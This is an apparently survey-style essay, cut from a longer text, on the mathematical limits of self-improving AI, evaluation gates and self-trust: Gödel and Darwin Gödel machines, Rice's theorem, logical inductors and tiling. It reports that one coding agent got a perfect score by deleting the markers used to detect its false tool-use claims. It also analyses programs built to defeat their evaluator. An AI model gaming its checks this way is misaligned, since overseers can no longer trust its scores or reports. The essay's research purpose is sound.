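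Even with this freedom, the machine stays within its original axioms. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) quotes Schmidhuber's 2006 description. The machine may replace its axioms only with theorems that follow from them, and it may change its utility function only if the new values are provably better by the old ones. Its guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of its original axioms. If they misdescribe the reservoir, the machine may prove that a harmful change is beneficial.

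The machine also has to ignore improvements it cannot prove. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The present version searches ZF's proofs for a contradiction and outputs 1 if it finds one. A proposed replacement outputs 1 at once. If ZF is consistent, the search never succeeds and the replacement is better, but proving that the replacement is better amounts to proving Con(ZF). A machine with ZF's axioms cannot do that, so it keeps searching.

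Adding Con(ZF) to the axioms handles this case but not others. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that under this score, any gate that relies on a fixed, sound proof system misses infinitely many improvements. The replacement that outputs 1 at once improves on exactly those programs that never output 1. A program that tries every possible proof can list all the cases in which the gate would accept this replacement. If the list left out only finitely many improvements, someone could add them by hand. They could then find out whether any given program ever outputs 1 by running it while watching the list, because the program would eventually either output 1 or appear on the list. This would solve a version of the halting problem, and Turing proved that no program can do that.

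### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang and colleagues, who presented the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025, considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. Their system uses benchmark tests instead. It works on coding agents, each of which consists of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The language model stays the same, and the agents rewrite the code around it. Starting from an archive with a single agent, the system repeats three steps:

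1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model reads the records of tasks that this agent failed and suggests a change, which the agent makes to a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the copy on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive also keeps low-scoring agents, because a good version may descend from a poor one. The gate at step 3 is therefore quite loose, and scores mainly affect which agents produce further versions.

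After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks that the team used from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Newer language models have since done far better on SWE-bench without rewriting the code around them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which a group including Schmidhuber presented later in 2025, changed how the search picks parents. Its designers had found that an agent's own score poorly predicted how well its descendants would do, so they estimated each agent's promise from its descendants' results.

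A program can also raise its score by interfering with the test. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted agents to stop falsely claiming to have run tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the team's software used to detect such claims.

### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

A more careful test would have caught that agent, but Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate can judge every possible change correctly.

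Moser and colleagues give a program a score of 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and a score of 0 otherwise. A candidate q improves on the current program p if its score is higher. The gate can be any program that takes p and q and always halts with a verdict. They ask for two guarantees. A reliable gate accepts only improvements, and a complete gate accepts every improvement.

Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Let q be a program that first runs the gate on p and q, and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

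- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. The gate has accepted a candidate that is no better than p.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. The gate has rejected an improvement.

Such a q exists because programs can refer to their own code. The gate makes a mistake whether it accepts or rejects q, so no gate is both reliable and complete. Either guarantee is easy to give alone, since a gate that rejects everything is reliable and one that accepts everything is complete.

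This is close to a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 about properties that depend only on what a program does with each input, such as "halts on every input". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as "has fewer than 100 lines", which is easy to check. Rice's theorem follows from the same kind of argument, with q switching between a behavior that has the property and one that does not.

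Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about gates nearly restates Rice's theorem and that their methods are standard. They add an explicit candidate that defeats a given gate by using the gate's own verdict. This resembles an AI system learning to satisfy its evaluator instead of doing its task. A system that proposes changes could learn to predict the gate by testing drafts on it, observing which changes it accepts, or reading its comments.

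Other observers can easily judge q by running the gate, seeing its verdict and working out what q will do. A second gate could judge q correctly in the same way, but it would have a contrary candidate of its own.

### Search, chance and secrecy

A self-improving program could manage without judging every candidate if it had a searcher that takes a list of proposals and either returns one improvement or reports that the list contains none. The searcher must always halt, and its answer must always be correct. It can even read the code of the program that generates the list.

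Rice's theorem doesn't directly rule this out, but a similar construction does. Suppose the first proposal, q, runs the searcher on the list that contains q, then outputs 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 otherwise. Every other proposal on the list is p itself. If the searcher returns q, then q is not an improvement. If it doesn't, then q is an improvement, so the searcher has to return something, but the only other program on the list is p, which is no improvement on itself.

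The requirement that the searcher halt is essential. If p is known to score 0, a searcher could run all the proposals side by side and return the first that outputs 1. It would find an improvement whenever one existed, but would run for ever if there were none. Given the list above, this searcher would wait for q while q waited for the searcher, and neither would finish. q would therefore never output 1, so the searcher would not have missed an improvement.

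Random choices don't help either. Suppose a gate may toss coins, always halts, and gives the right verdict with probability at least two thirds on every pair of programs. Because it halts on every sequence of tosses, there are only finitely many sequences for each pair. A deterministic program can try them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least one half. That program would be a deterministic gate that is always right, which is impossible.

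Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to build, but q still exists. A gate that changes over time has a different contrary candidate in each of its states. Secrecy may still be useful, since a designer often cares more about the changes someone will actually propose than about every possible change.

Moser and colleagues note that their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not simply a program that always halts with a verdict. This leaves a role for human oversight but is not evidence that a person would judge more accurately, since a person with an hour to read a million lines of code will also make mistakes.

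### Limits on time and proposals

Both guarantees become possible if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed time. Let the bounded score be 1 if the program outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The searcher also limits how many proposals it considers and how long it waits for each one. It then runs the current program and each proposal for T steps and returns the first proposal with a higher score. This search always halts, and it finds an improvement in the bounded score whenever there is one among the proposals that arrive within its limits.

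The contrary candidate q no longer works because it has to run the searcher first. The searcher may spend T steps on each of many proposals, so it takes more than T steps in all. Candidate q runs out of time before the searcher finishes and gets a bounded score of 0, so the searcher is right to pass it over. But the guarantee covers only the bounded score. With unlimited time, q would output 1, so by the original score the searcher has missed an improvement.

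The limits can depend on the programs, as long as the searcher can calculate them beforehand. Moser and colleagues also extend the result to programs that interact with their surroundings. For a reservoir, the designer could limit the number of valve settings, sensor readings and time steps, cap the computing time for each decision, and use fractions for the weather probabilities. A program could then calculate each controller's expected reward exactly. If the description used arbitrary real numbers, a program could approximate the rewards as closely as desired but could not always tell whether two were equal. In that case, the gate could require each change to show a gain of at least some fixed amount.

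### When the measured score rises and the true score falls

The bounded score can also mislead a gate over a series of updates, even without a program that runs the gate inside itself. Suppose there are six tasks. The true score is the number that a program eventually gets right, and the measured score is the number that it gets right before a time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of versions like this:

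| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and ruins another. The gate accepts every update because the measured score rises by one each time, even though the true score falls by one. With more tasks, the series can continue longer, and the final version always solves half as many tasks as the first.

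The gate meets its guarantee, and nobody is trying to deceive it, but it cannot detect the loss because a slow correct answer and a wrong answer both score 0. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. In this example, a long enough limit would show that version 0 solves all six tasks and version 3 only three. But for any fixed limit, one could build a similar series in which the slow answers exceed it. It is an open question how quickly such losses can build up when proposals adapt to the schedule of longer tests.

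### Claims that nobody can certify an AI system

Other recent papers draw broader conclusions about AI from the same mathematics. What they prove depends heavily on their definitions.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers procedures that decide whether a system is aligned, meaning that it scores well enough on some formally defined objective that covers all inputs. The paper argues that no procedure can have all three of these properties:

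- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it never rejects an aligned system.
- **Tractability:** its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the system's size.

Rice's theorem rules out a checking procedure that is both sound and complete for programs in general. For common types of neural network, checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so no tractable method works in every case unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. Agarwal notes that language models with a fixed context window and finite precision are not fully general computers, so only the NP-completeness result applies to them. The obstacle for these models is the amount of computation required, since a program could in principle go through all their possible inputs.

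The rest of the argument is about testing. Consider a system that outputs 1 for every number between 0 and 1 that is above some threshold, and call it aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 give the same results for thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06, but only the first system is aligned. However many numbers someone tests, an aligned system and a misaligned one could still differ only between the test points, so a sound tester would have to reject both.

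This assumes that the tester sees only the system's outputs. Agarwal's own definition gives the procedure the system itself, and a procedure that reads the threshold can answer the question immediately. Agarwal's experiment also shows that a finite calculation can cover infinitely many inputs. It used a small neural network that was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. A standard method calculated a guaranteed lower limit for the output over whole sub-regions. It certified a sub-region covering 49% of the square but failed on those covering 64% or more. Some of these failures may reflect real errors in the network, because it was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points.

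The argument about testing still establishes a serious limit on evaluations that only sample a system's behavior, but it doesn't show that a tractable procedure that reads the code must be incomplete. Agarwal has to rely on the difficulty of the calculation to show that.

#### Safety after the next change

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a program that is safe now will still be safe after its next self-modification. A fixed rule turns each program into its next version, and "safe" can be any property that Rice's theorem covers. Under certain conditions on the rule, no program can decide in every case whether a program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe.

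Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even someone who knows the present version is safe has no general way to tell whether the next one will be. He also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing. These conclusions don't follow from the theorem. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and each modification deletes all its answers except the one for input 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so anyone who knows the present version is safe can tell that the next one won't be. The difficult question in this example is whether the present version is safe.

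For some other rules, the stronger claim is true. Suppose a program is safe if it gives an answer for input 0, and each modification makes the new version do on input 0 what the old version did on input 1. Knowing that the present version answers input 0 doesn't help, in general, to decide whether it answers input 1, and so whether the next version will be safe. But the designer can choose a rule that requires every version's moves to pass a fixed test that keeps the reservoir below its limit. The program can then keep changing forever, and one proof covers all its versions.

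Gumbau Mezquita applies the same reasoning to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. According to this argument, an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it checks, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end. The theorem assumes that every supervisor also modifies itself in ways that can make it unsafe. But a proof checker such as Lean's kernel doesn't modify itself, and it can check the work of a far more capable prover. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a weaker supervisor would inspect only finitely many inputs and miss violations on others. That is a good objection to testing, but a finite proof can establish a claim about every input.

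The paper also considers finite computers. An exhaustive search can in principle settle whether a system is safe on one finite machine, though it may take far too long. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure, so no general method can certify safety on all possible finite machines. But someone who runs a reservoir needs a guarantee only for the machines that will control it.

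#### Safe, trusted and as good as a person

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define their terms as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

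They prove that no system can be all three. Let A be a system that judges whether programs always halt. Now consider a program that asks A about itself. If A answers that the program halts, the program runs for ever, and otherwise it stops at once. A safe system can't answer that it halts, because that answer would be false. So if A is safe, the program halts. People who trust A can complete this proof, while A can never give the correct answer. (This version assumes that A always responds. The full proof does not need that assumption.)

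*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan's revised version for a 2026 conference, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". The new terms fit the definitions better, because a system could do great harm without ever making a false claim, and one that fails on a single puzzle about itself could still outperform people at everything else.

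The revised paper extends the result from halting to other properties of a program's behavior, such as never entering a harmful state. Both versions also cover questions with a time limit. For any T, there is a program that doesn't halt within T steps if A is accurate. People who trust A have a short proof of this, but A needs nearly T steps to give the answer. Even if A can answer with probabilities, always halts, and is always within 0.25 of the true probability, it must abstain on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

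People would fail the same test if a program could predict their answers. Suppose a program predicts whether Alice will say that it halts, then does the opposite. Bob, who trusts Alice never to make a false claim, can prove that the program halts, but Alice can't say so without being wrong. By this definition, Alice doesn't reason at a human level. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem shows that an accurate system can't correctly answer some questions about its own answers, even when an observer can. They don't claim that people reason better than AI systems in general.

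### How Rice's limit differs from Löb's

Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for every program. Every tester misjudges some program or fails to give a verdict on it, whatever axioms the tester uses. A gate based on ZF can settle cases that a gate based on PA cannot, but it still fails on some program. The theorem does not rule out checking a particular program. For any one program and property, either a tester that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

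Designers can therefore avoid the problem by building programs that are easy to check. For example, a gate could accept only programs written in a language where every loop runs a fixed number of times. All such programs halt, so the gate would only need to check that the program follows the language's rules. Milawa's kernel likewise accepts a new checker only with a proof of its fidelity, and Davis designed his checkers so that he could supply those proofs. Gates like these reject some good programs, but a designer who can write another version that passes may lose little.

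Löb's theorem prevents the agent A1 from approving one particular successor, A0, even though A1 knows all of A0's code. A0 doesn't run A1 or try to contradict its verdict. Simplifying A0's code doesn't help as long as A0 still acts on proofs in T. Stronger axioms help A1 approve A0, but they cannot produce a gate that is right about every program.

The program in Panigrahy and Sharan's proof resembles both. Like Moser and colleagues' candidate, it gets a verdict and does the opposite. But it is a single program with known code, and people can prove that it halts by assuming that A is accurate, which is similar to assuming the reflection principle. Suppose A outputs "it halts" whenever it finds a proof in its own axioms. If A could also prove from those axioms that it is accurate, it would prove that the program halts and output that answer, and the program would then run forever.

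A Gödel machine can run into both kinds of limit. It misses some improvements because no fixed set of axioms proves them all. It may also be unable to approve a faster version of its own proof searcher. It might prove from the code that the new searcher will find the same proofs in half the time. But the benefit of finding them sooner depends on the rewrites the machine will then make, and each will rest on a proof it has not yet seen. To show in general that those rewrites will be improvements, it would have to prove that whatever follows from its axioms is true.

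## Logical inductors and bounded claims of consistency

A Gödel machine requires proof before it changes itself, so it may have to reject a faster version of its own proof searcher. A program that acts on probabilities would only have to assign a high probability to the new version's conclusions being true. It might even come to rely on a successor that uses ZF's axioms. None of the proof-based repairs allows an agent that uses PA's axioms to do this.

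Standard probability theory doesn't provide such a program. By its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In PA, "1 + 1 = 2" implies every theorem, so a reasoner that is certain of "1 + 1 = 2" must be certain of every theorem. If ZF is consistent, one of these theorems is that no ZF-proof of 0 = 1 has fewer than a googolplex symbols. The reasoner would have to be certain of that before checking any proofs.

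### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a standard for probabilities that change as a program thinks for longer. Each day the program states its probability for every sentence as a price, between $0 and $1, for a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A price of 75 cents for Goldbach's conjecture means a probability of 75%. Alongside the program, a slower process publishes theorems. For a reasoner based on PA, it might publish by day n every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

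Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the posted prices. On day n, a trader may compute for a time bounded by a fixed power of n. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. It would spend money with no return until the proof appeared, but after that it would gain 50 cents a day without limit.

Some shares are in sentences that have not yet been proved or disproved. To value them, the definition uses every assignment of true or false to sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains have no limit. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits the market, and a program that posts such prices is a logical inductor.

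A trader can profit even from sentences that PA never settles. For Gödel's sentence G, PA proves that exactly one of G and Prov_PA(G) is true, but not which. Suppose G costs 20 cents and Prov_PA(G) costs 30. A trader that buys ten shares of each pays $5 for shares that are together worth $10. To prevent this, the two prices must rise until they add up to about $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a program can post such prices. Their algorithm combines all efficient traders into one, limiting each trader's budget and giving each successive trader less weight. On day n, it looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars, whichever sentences are true. The combined trader's total gain then never exceeds $1.

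Such prices exist because the amount a trader buys or sells must vary continuously with the price. Consider the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the share is a bargain. Otherwise the sentence is false and the share is worthless. A trader that could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price would trade at every price. But if its orders must change continuously from buying to selling, there is some price at which it does neither.

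### Trusting ZF up to a limit

Suppose a program can generate a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ..., writing down φ_n in time polynomial in n. However long the proofs are, the price a logical inductor assigns to φ_n on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If the price kept falling 10 cents short, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect the dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

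Their theorem about stronger theories follows from this. Let U be any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, let f be any computable function, and let φ_n be the sentence

U yields no contradiction within f(n) symbols.

The price of φ_n on day n approaches $1. PA proves each φ_n, since checking every string of up to f(n) symbols is a finite computation. φ_n is quick to write down because it contains f's definition instead of the number f(n). U may be far stronger than PA. If U is ZF and f(n) is 10^(10^n), an exhaustive check soon becomes infeasible, but from some day onwards, a reasoner based on PA still gives φ_n a probability above 99% on day n.

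The reasoner can therefore make limited use of ZF's proofs. Suppose ZF proves that some plan never lets the reservoir overflow. If the plan did cause an overflow at step t, ZF could also prove that by calculation, which would be a contradiction. The length of that contradiction depends on t and on the length of the original proof. So a reasoner nearly certain that ZF yields no contradiction of that length can be nearly certain that the reservoir will not overflow in the first t steps. A logical inductor's prices come to reflect implications like this one, provided a program can list them quickly. PA could in principle prove the same bounded claim by a long calculation, so using ZF's proof only saves the reasoner time.

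Garrabrant and colleagues call the theorem "unimpressive" on its own, because a program that treats every theory as consistent until it finds a contradiction would satisfy it too. Unlike that program, a logical inductor doesn't always need to find a contradiction first. If another program can quickly write down a series of inconsistent theories, the price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n also approaches $1 as n grows, even if the contradictions are too long to find by then.

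A designer cannot use any of this to determine whether ZF is consistent, since the theorem assumes that it is. The theorem also applies to every consistent theory, even an unsound one such as PA + ¬Con(PA). Confidence that U yields no contradiction of a given length is therefore no reason to trust a proof in U that an outlet will eventually open.

### Why Con(ZF) stays uncertain

If ZF is consistent, PA proves neither Con(ZF) nor its negation, and the price of the unbounded claim, Con(ZF), settles strictly between $0 and $1. It settles because a trader could otherwise make unlimited profit by buying low and selling high as the price kept swinging.

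A trader could start with $1 and buy one share of Con(ZF) when the price falls to 50 cents, another when it falls to 25 cents, and so on. If the price fell towards zero, the trader would collect any number of shares for a total of at most $1. Because PA never refutes Con(ZF), some assignment that agrees with all the published theorems makes every share worth $1. The trader's possible gains would therefore have no limit, which the criterion forbids.

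A second trader can do the same with shares in ¬Con(ZF). PA never proves Con(ZF), so there is always an assignment that makes ¬Con(ZF) true, even though no particular number is the code of a contradiction. The price of ¬Con(ZF) therefore also stays above zero, and Con(ZF) never approaches certainty. The theorem also doesn't imply that the price of Con(ZF) ends up high.

So the reasoner becomes nearly certain of every bounded claim but remains unsure of the general one. PA likewise proves each case without proving that every case is true, and the reasoner learns only from PA's theorems.

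A designer who believes Con(ZF) can still use that belief by dividing the price of "φ and Con(ZF)" by the price of Con(ZF), which gives a probability for φ assuming ZF is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional probabilities form a logical inductor for PA + Con(ZF). But someone has to decide to adopt the new axiom, as with reflection principles.

### No deadline for learning

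These results describe the long run, but a reservoir's controller has to act on a particular day. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so someone could set every price to zero on day 23, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2", and the program would still satisfy the logical induction criterion.

No program can calculate when the prices become reliable. Suppose one could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. A program could then decide whether PA proves a given φ by searching for a proof while checking the price against smaller and smaller margins. If φ is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, the price settles below $1, so it eventually falls outside one of the margins after the calculated day. But no program can decide in every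 case whether PA proves a sentence.

The known algorithm is also far too slow to run on problems of useful size, because it simulates more and more traders and finds suitable prices by trying possibilities one after another. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm doesn't choose actions either. A reasoner based on PA can come to trust ZF's proofs within limits, but it has no guarantee that its trust at any given time is justified.

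### What a proof of the bounded claim costs

A controller that requires proofs can also accept a weaker, bounded claim of consistency, Con_U(n), which states that no U-proof of 0 = 1 has n or fewer symbols. If U is consistent, PA can prove Con_U(n) by checking every string of up to n symbols, but the length of that proof grows exponentially with n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) surveys what is known about shorter proofs.

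Much shorter proofs exist for PA's bounded consistency. Pudlák showed that PA can prove Con_PA(n) in a number of symbols bounded by a fixed power of n, and that ZF can do the same for Con_ZF(n). A proof with n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity. PA can therefore prove that every line of such a proof is true, and hence that no line is 0 = 1. The hard part is showing that the definition of truth and the proofs of its properties stay short enough. Friedman's lower bound, also a fixed power of n, rules out drastically shorter proofs.

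This helps an agent that builds a copy of itself. Suppose the goal is to avoid an overflow for t steps, and the copy considers only PA-proofs of at most n symbols. The axioms that describe the reservoir make little difference here. As in the case of ZF, a PA-proof that a failing plan would succeed would lead to a contradiction of limited length. The parent can rule out contradictions of that length with a proof whose length is a fixed power of the limit. The certificate still grows with the copy's search limit, as Critch's theorem requires, but the parent doesn't have to check every proof that the copy might find.

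The cost depends on which theory certifies which:

| Theory that gives the proof | Claim about proofs of up to n symbols | Length of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| ZF | PA yields no contradiction | About log n |
| PA | PA yields no contradiction | A fixed power of n |
| PA | ZF yields no contradiction | Exponential in n by exhaustive check; a fixed power of n might be enough |

In the first row, ZF proves Con(PA) once and then only has to write down the number n.

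Pudlák conjectures that no fixed power of n is enough in the last row. More generally, he conjectures that if T proves Con(S), then no fixed power of n bounds the lengths of S-proofs of Con_T(n). *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) states the conjecture for a theory S and the stronger theory S + Con(S). If every theory S had short proofs of this kind for S + Con(S), the proofs would combine. S would then have short proofs for every theory reached by repeating this step a finite number of times, which seems implausible.

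Certifying a logically stronger theory does not always require long proofs. Pavel Hrubeš proved that for suitable theories S and T, where T contains S, some true Π1 sentence φ is unprovable in T, yet S has short proofs of the bounded consistency of S + φ. His φ is self-referential and of no practical interest, but the result shows that a parent can sometimes certify a slightly stronger successor, up to a limit, with proofs of moderate length.

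A proof of Pudlák's conjecture would also show that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P ≠ NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a program can check quickly, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. The question "Does U yield a contradiction within n symbols?" belongs to NP, because the contradiction is itself a short proof of "yes". If NP and coNP were the same class, "no" answers would have short proofs too. One could then design a single theory that accepts all these proofs, and it would have short proofs of the bounded consistency of every consistent theory. The conjecture implies that no such theory exists.

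### Trusting later beliefs

A logical inductor's trust in ZF concerns a stronger theory. Its trust in its own later prices concerns an equal that has had more time to think. Garrabrant and colleagues' self-trust theorem says roughly that

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

If a logical inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, then on that supposition it already gives φ at least 95%, even if it otherwise considers φ unlikely. It can therefore go from "I will be confident of Good(b)" to being confident of Good(b), which is the kind of step A1 could not take from "T proves Good(b)" to "b is good".

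The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold, I, which is 0 if the later price of φ is not above p, 1 if it is clearly above p, and something in between if it is barely above p. The sentence φ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then, for any sequence of sentences that a program can write down quickly, the expected value of φ·I is at least p times the expected value of I, up to an error that shrinks to zero as the days pass.

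The theorem would be false with a sharp threshold. One counterexample is the sentence "on that later day, my price will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so the reasoner should give it a probability near zero on that supposition, not 50%. With the gradual threshold, the reasoner can trust its later prices in general and still recognise that they will be wrong about such a sentence. On that day, the price is so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

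The theorem covers a successor that continues the same market and reports its prices. It does not show that acting on those prices is wise, and like the other results, it gives no bound on when its guarantee takes hold.

An earlier proposal also gave up exact self-knowledge. Suppose a reasoner is certain of every truth about its own probabilities, and let H be a sentence equivalent to "the probability of H is below 50%". If H's probability is below 50%, the reasoner is certain of this and therefore of H, so H's probability is also 100%, a contradiction. If H's probability is 50% or more, the reasoner is certain that H is false, so H's probability is also 0%, again a contradiction.

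In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a weaker reflection principle in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. H can then have a probability of exactly 50%. The reasoner is certain that this probability lies within any range around 50%, such as 49.9% to 50.1%, however narrow, but it isn't certain whether the probability is below 50%. Demski notes that the system avoids contradiction but isn't computationally feasible. Logical inductors provide a computable approximation, since their beliefs about their own current prices become more and more accurate.

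### Estimates that new arguments can overturn

A logical inductor comes to trust ZF because similar claims keep turning out true. Mathematicians often have a better reason to believe an unproved claim, namely an argument that falls short of a proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu ask whether a program could weigh such arguments.

Their main example is pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)^2, so there should be about N/(ln N)^2 such pairs below N, and infinitely many overall. By the same argument, there should be infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. Someone using this argument would give that false claim a probability of 1 until they noticed that one of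 any two neighbouring numbers is even.

A heuristic estimator would take a claim and a set of arguments and output a probability, which it would revise when given new arguments. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments. They know of no estimator with all six, and they expect that even a good one would sometimes become less accurate after receiving a valid argument.

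Such an estimator might be able to trust itself by treating "my estimates are usually accurate" as a default and withdrawing it when someone points out a systematic error, whereas a theory cannot withdraw a theorem. This is only a possibility until someone constructs an estimator and shows that it has this property. Christiano and colleagues point out that an estimator that treats a claim about every number as a long list of independent claims gives nearly all such claims a probability of 0. Con(ZF), the claim at issue here, has this form, so a crude estimator of this kind would do badly on it.

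### Tiling by expected utility

An agent that trusts its later beliefs might still have reason to rewrite its code. Armstrong left open whether agents that reason with probabilities would tile. In 2025, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport sketched theorems showing that some do under certain assumptions.

Their agents use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent responds to an observation in the way its original beliefs recommend, as if it had committed to that response before observing anything. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. After seeing heads, an ordinary agent refuses because it gains nothing by paying. An updateless agent pays because a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. It doesn't need to change its code to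 bind itself to this policy, so it is a natural candidate for tiling.

The simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Any plan that includes self-modification has the same outward effects as some plan that doesn't. If rewards depend only on what an agent does, not on how it decides, the two plans are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its choices in a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision.

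An agent that makes each choice separately may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, even though pressing green both times would earn more. Such an agent could gain by changing its code. The second theorem assumes that these problems never arise, which comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

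In the third theorem, the agent knows how it will choose later but not what it will choose. Suppose a modification would force the agent to do c in some later situation.

1. By a fairness assumption, making the modification is worth the same as leaving the code alone and doing c anyway.
2. Doing c is worth no more than doing the best available action in that situation.
3. The agent expects its own later choice to be worth at least as much as that best action.
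4. It knows that it will make this choice if it leaves its code alone, so the modification gains nothing.

The proof assumes that a modification changes the response to only one observation and cannot force further modifications. It also assumes that the later choice remains the best one, given what the agent does now. Step 3 is the most demanding, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Deep Blue's programmers trusted its search without knowing this.

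Even if all the assumptions hold, the agent may make changes it is indifferent to. The theorem also doesn't cover a successor that reasons from stronger axioms, because a modification in this setting can only replace one action with another.

Logical induction doesn't yet supply the realistic beliefs that these agents lack, because it doesn't fit updateless decision theory. An updateless agent relies on its original beliefs, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. The agent must also consider every belief state it might later be in, but a sentence listing all of a logical inductor's current prices is far longer than any sentence it currently prices. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra conditions on beliefs about such long sentences. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport conjecture that these conditions and some others would lead to better tiling theorems, which they expect to be "still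 woefully unrealistic".

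## A weaker AI model vouching for a stronger one

The agents in these tiling theorems are idealised, but developers already use language models to grade the answers of other language models. As models improve, the grader may be weaker than the model it grades. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post from 2013, Yudkowsky summed up the Löbian problem roughly by saying that a mathematical system can prove only weaker systems sound. Applied to AI models, this suggests an argument that no model can vouch for a stronger one:

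1. The judge reasons in a fixed formal system, T.
2. The judge approves a successor only by proving something in T.
3. What it proves is that the successor is sound, so that everything the successor concludes is true.
4. The successor reasons in a theory that is logically stronger than T, and proves arithmetical sentences that T does not.
5. Therefore the judge never approves the successor.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because a theory that proves another theory sound also proves all of that theory's arithmetical theorems. The argument applies to language models only if its premises describe them.

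### Whether a language model has axioms

A language model is a neural network that computes probabilities for the next piece of text. It learns from a very large amount of text, including textbooks on PA and ZFC as well as many false proofs. Nothing in the network marks certain sentences as axioms.

Someone could still define a theory E for the model from the outside, by asking it about each arithmetical sentence in turn, always with the same wording and settings, and taking the sentences it accepts as axioms. If E is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, Gödel's second theorem applies to it even though the model is a neural network, so E does not prove Con(E).

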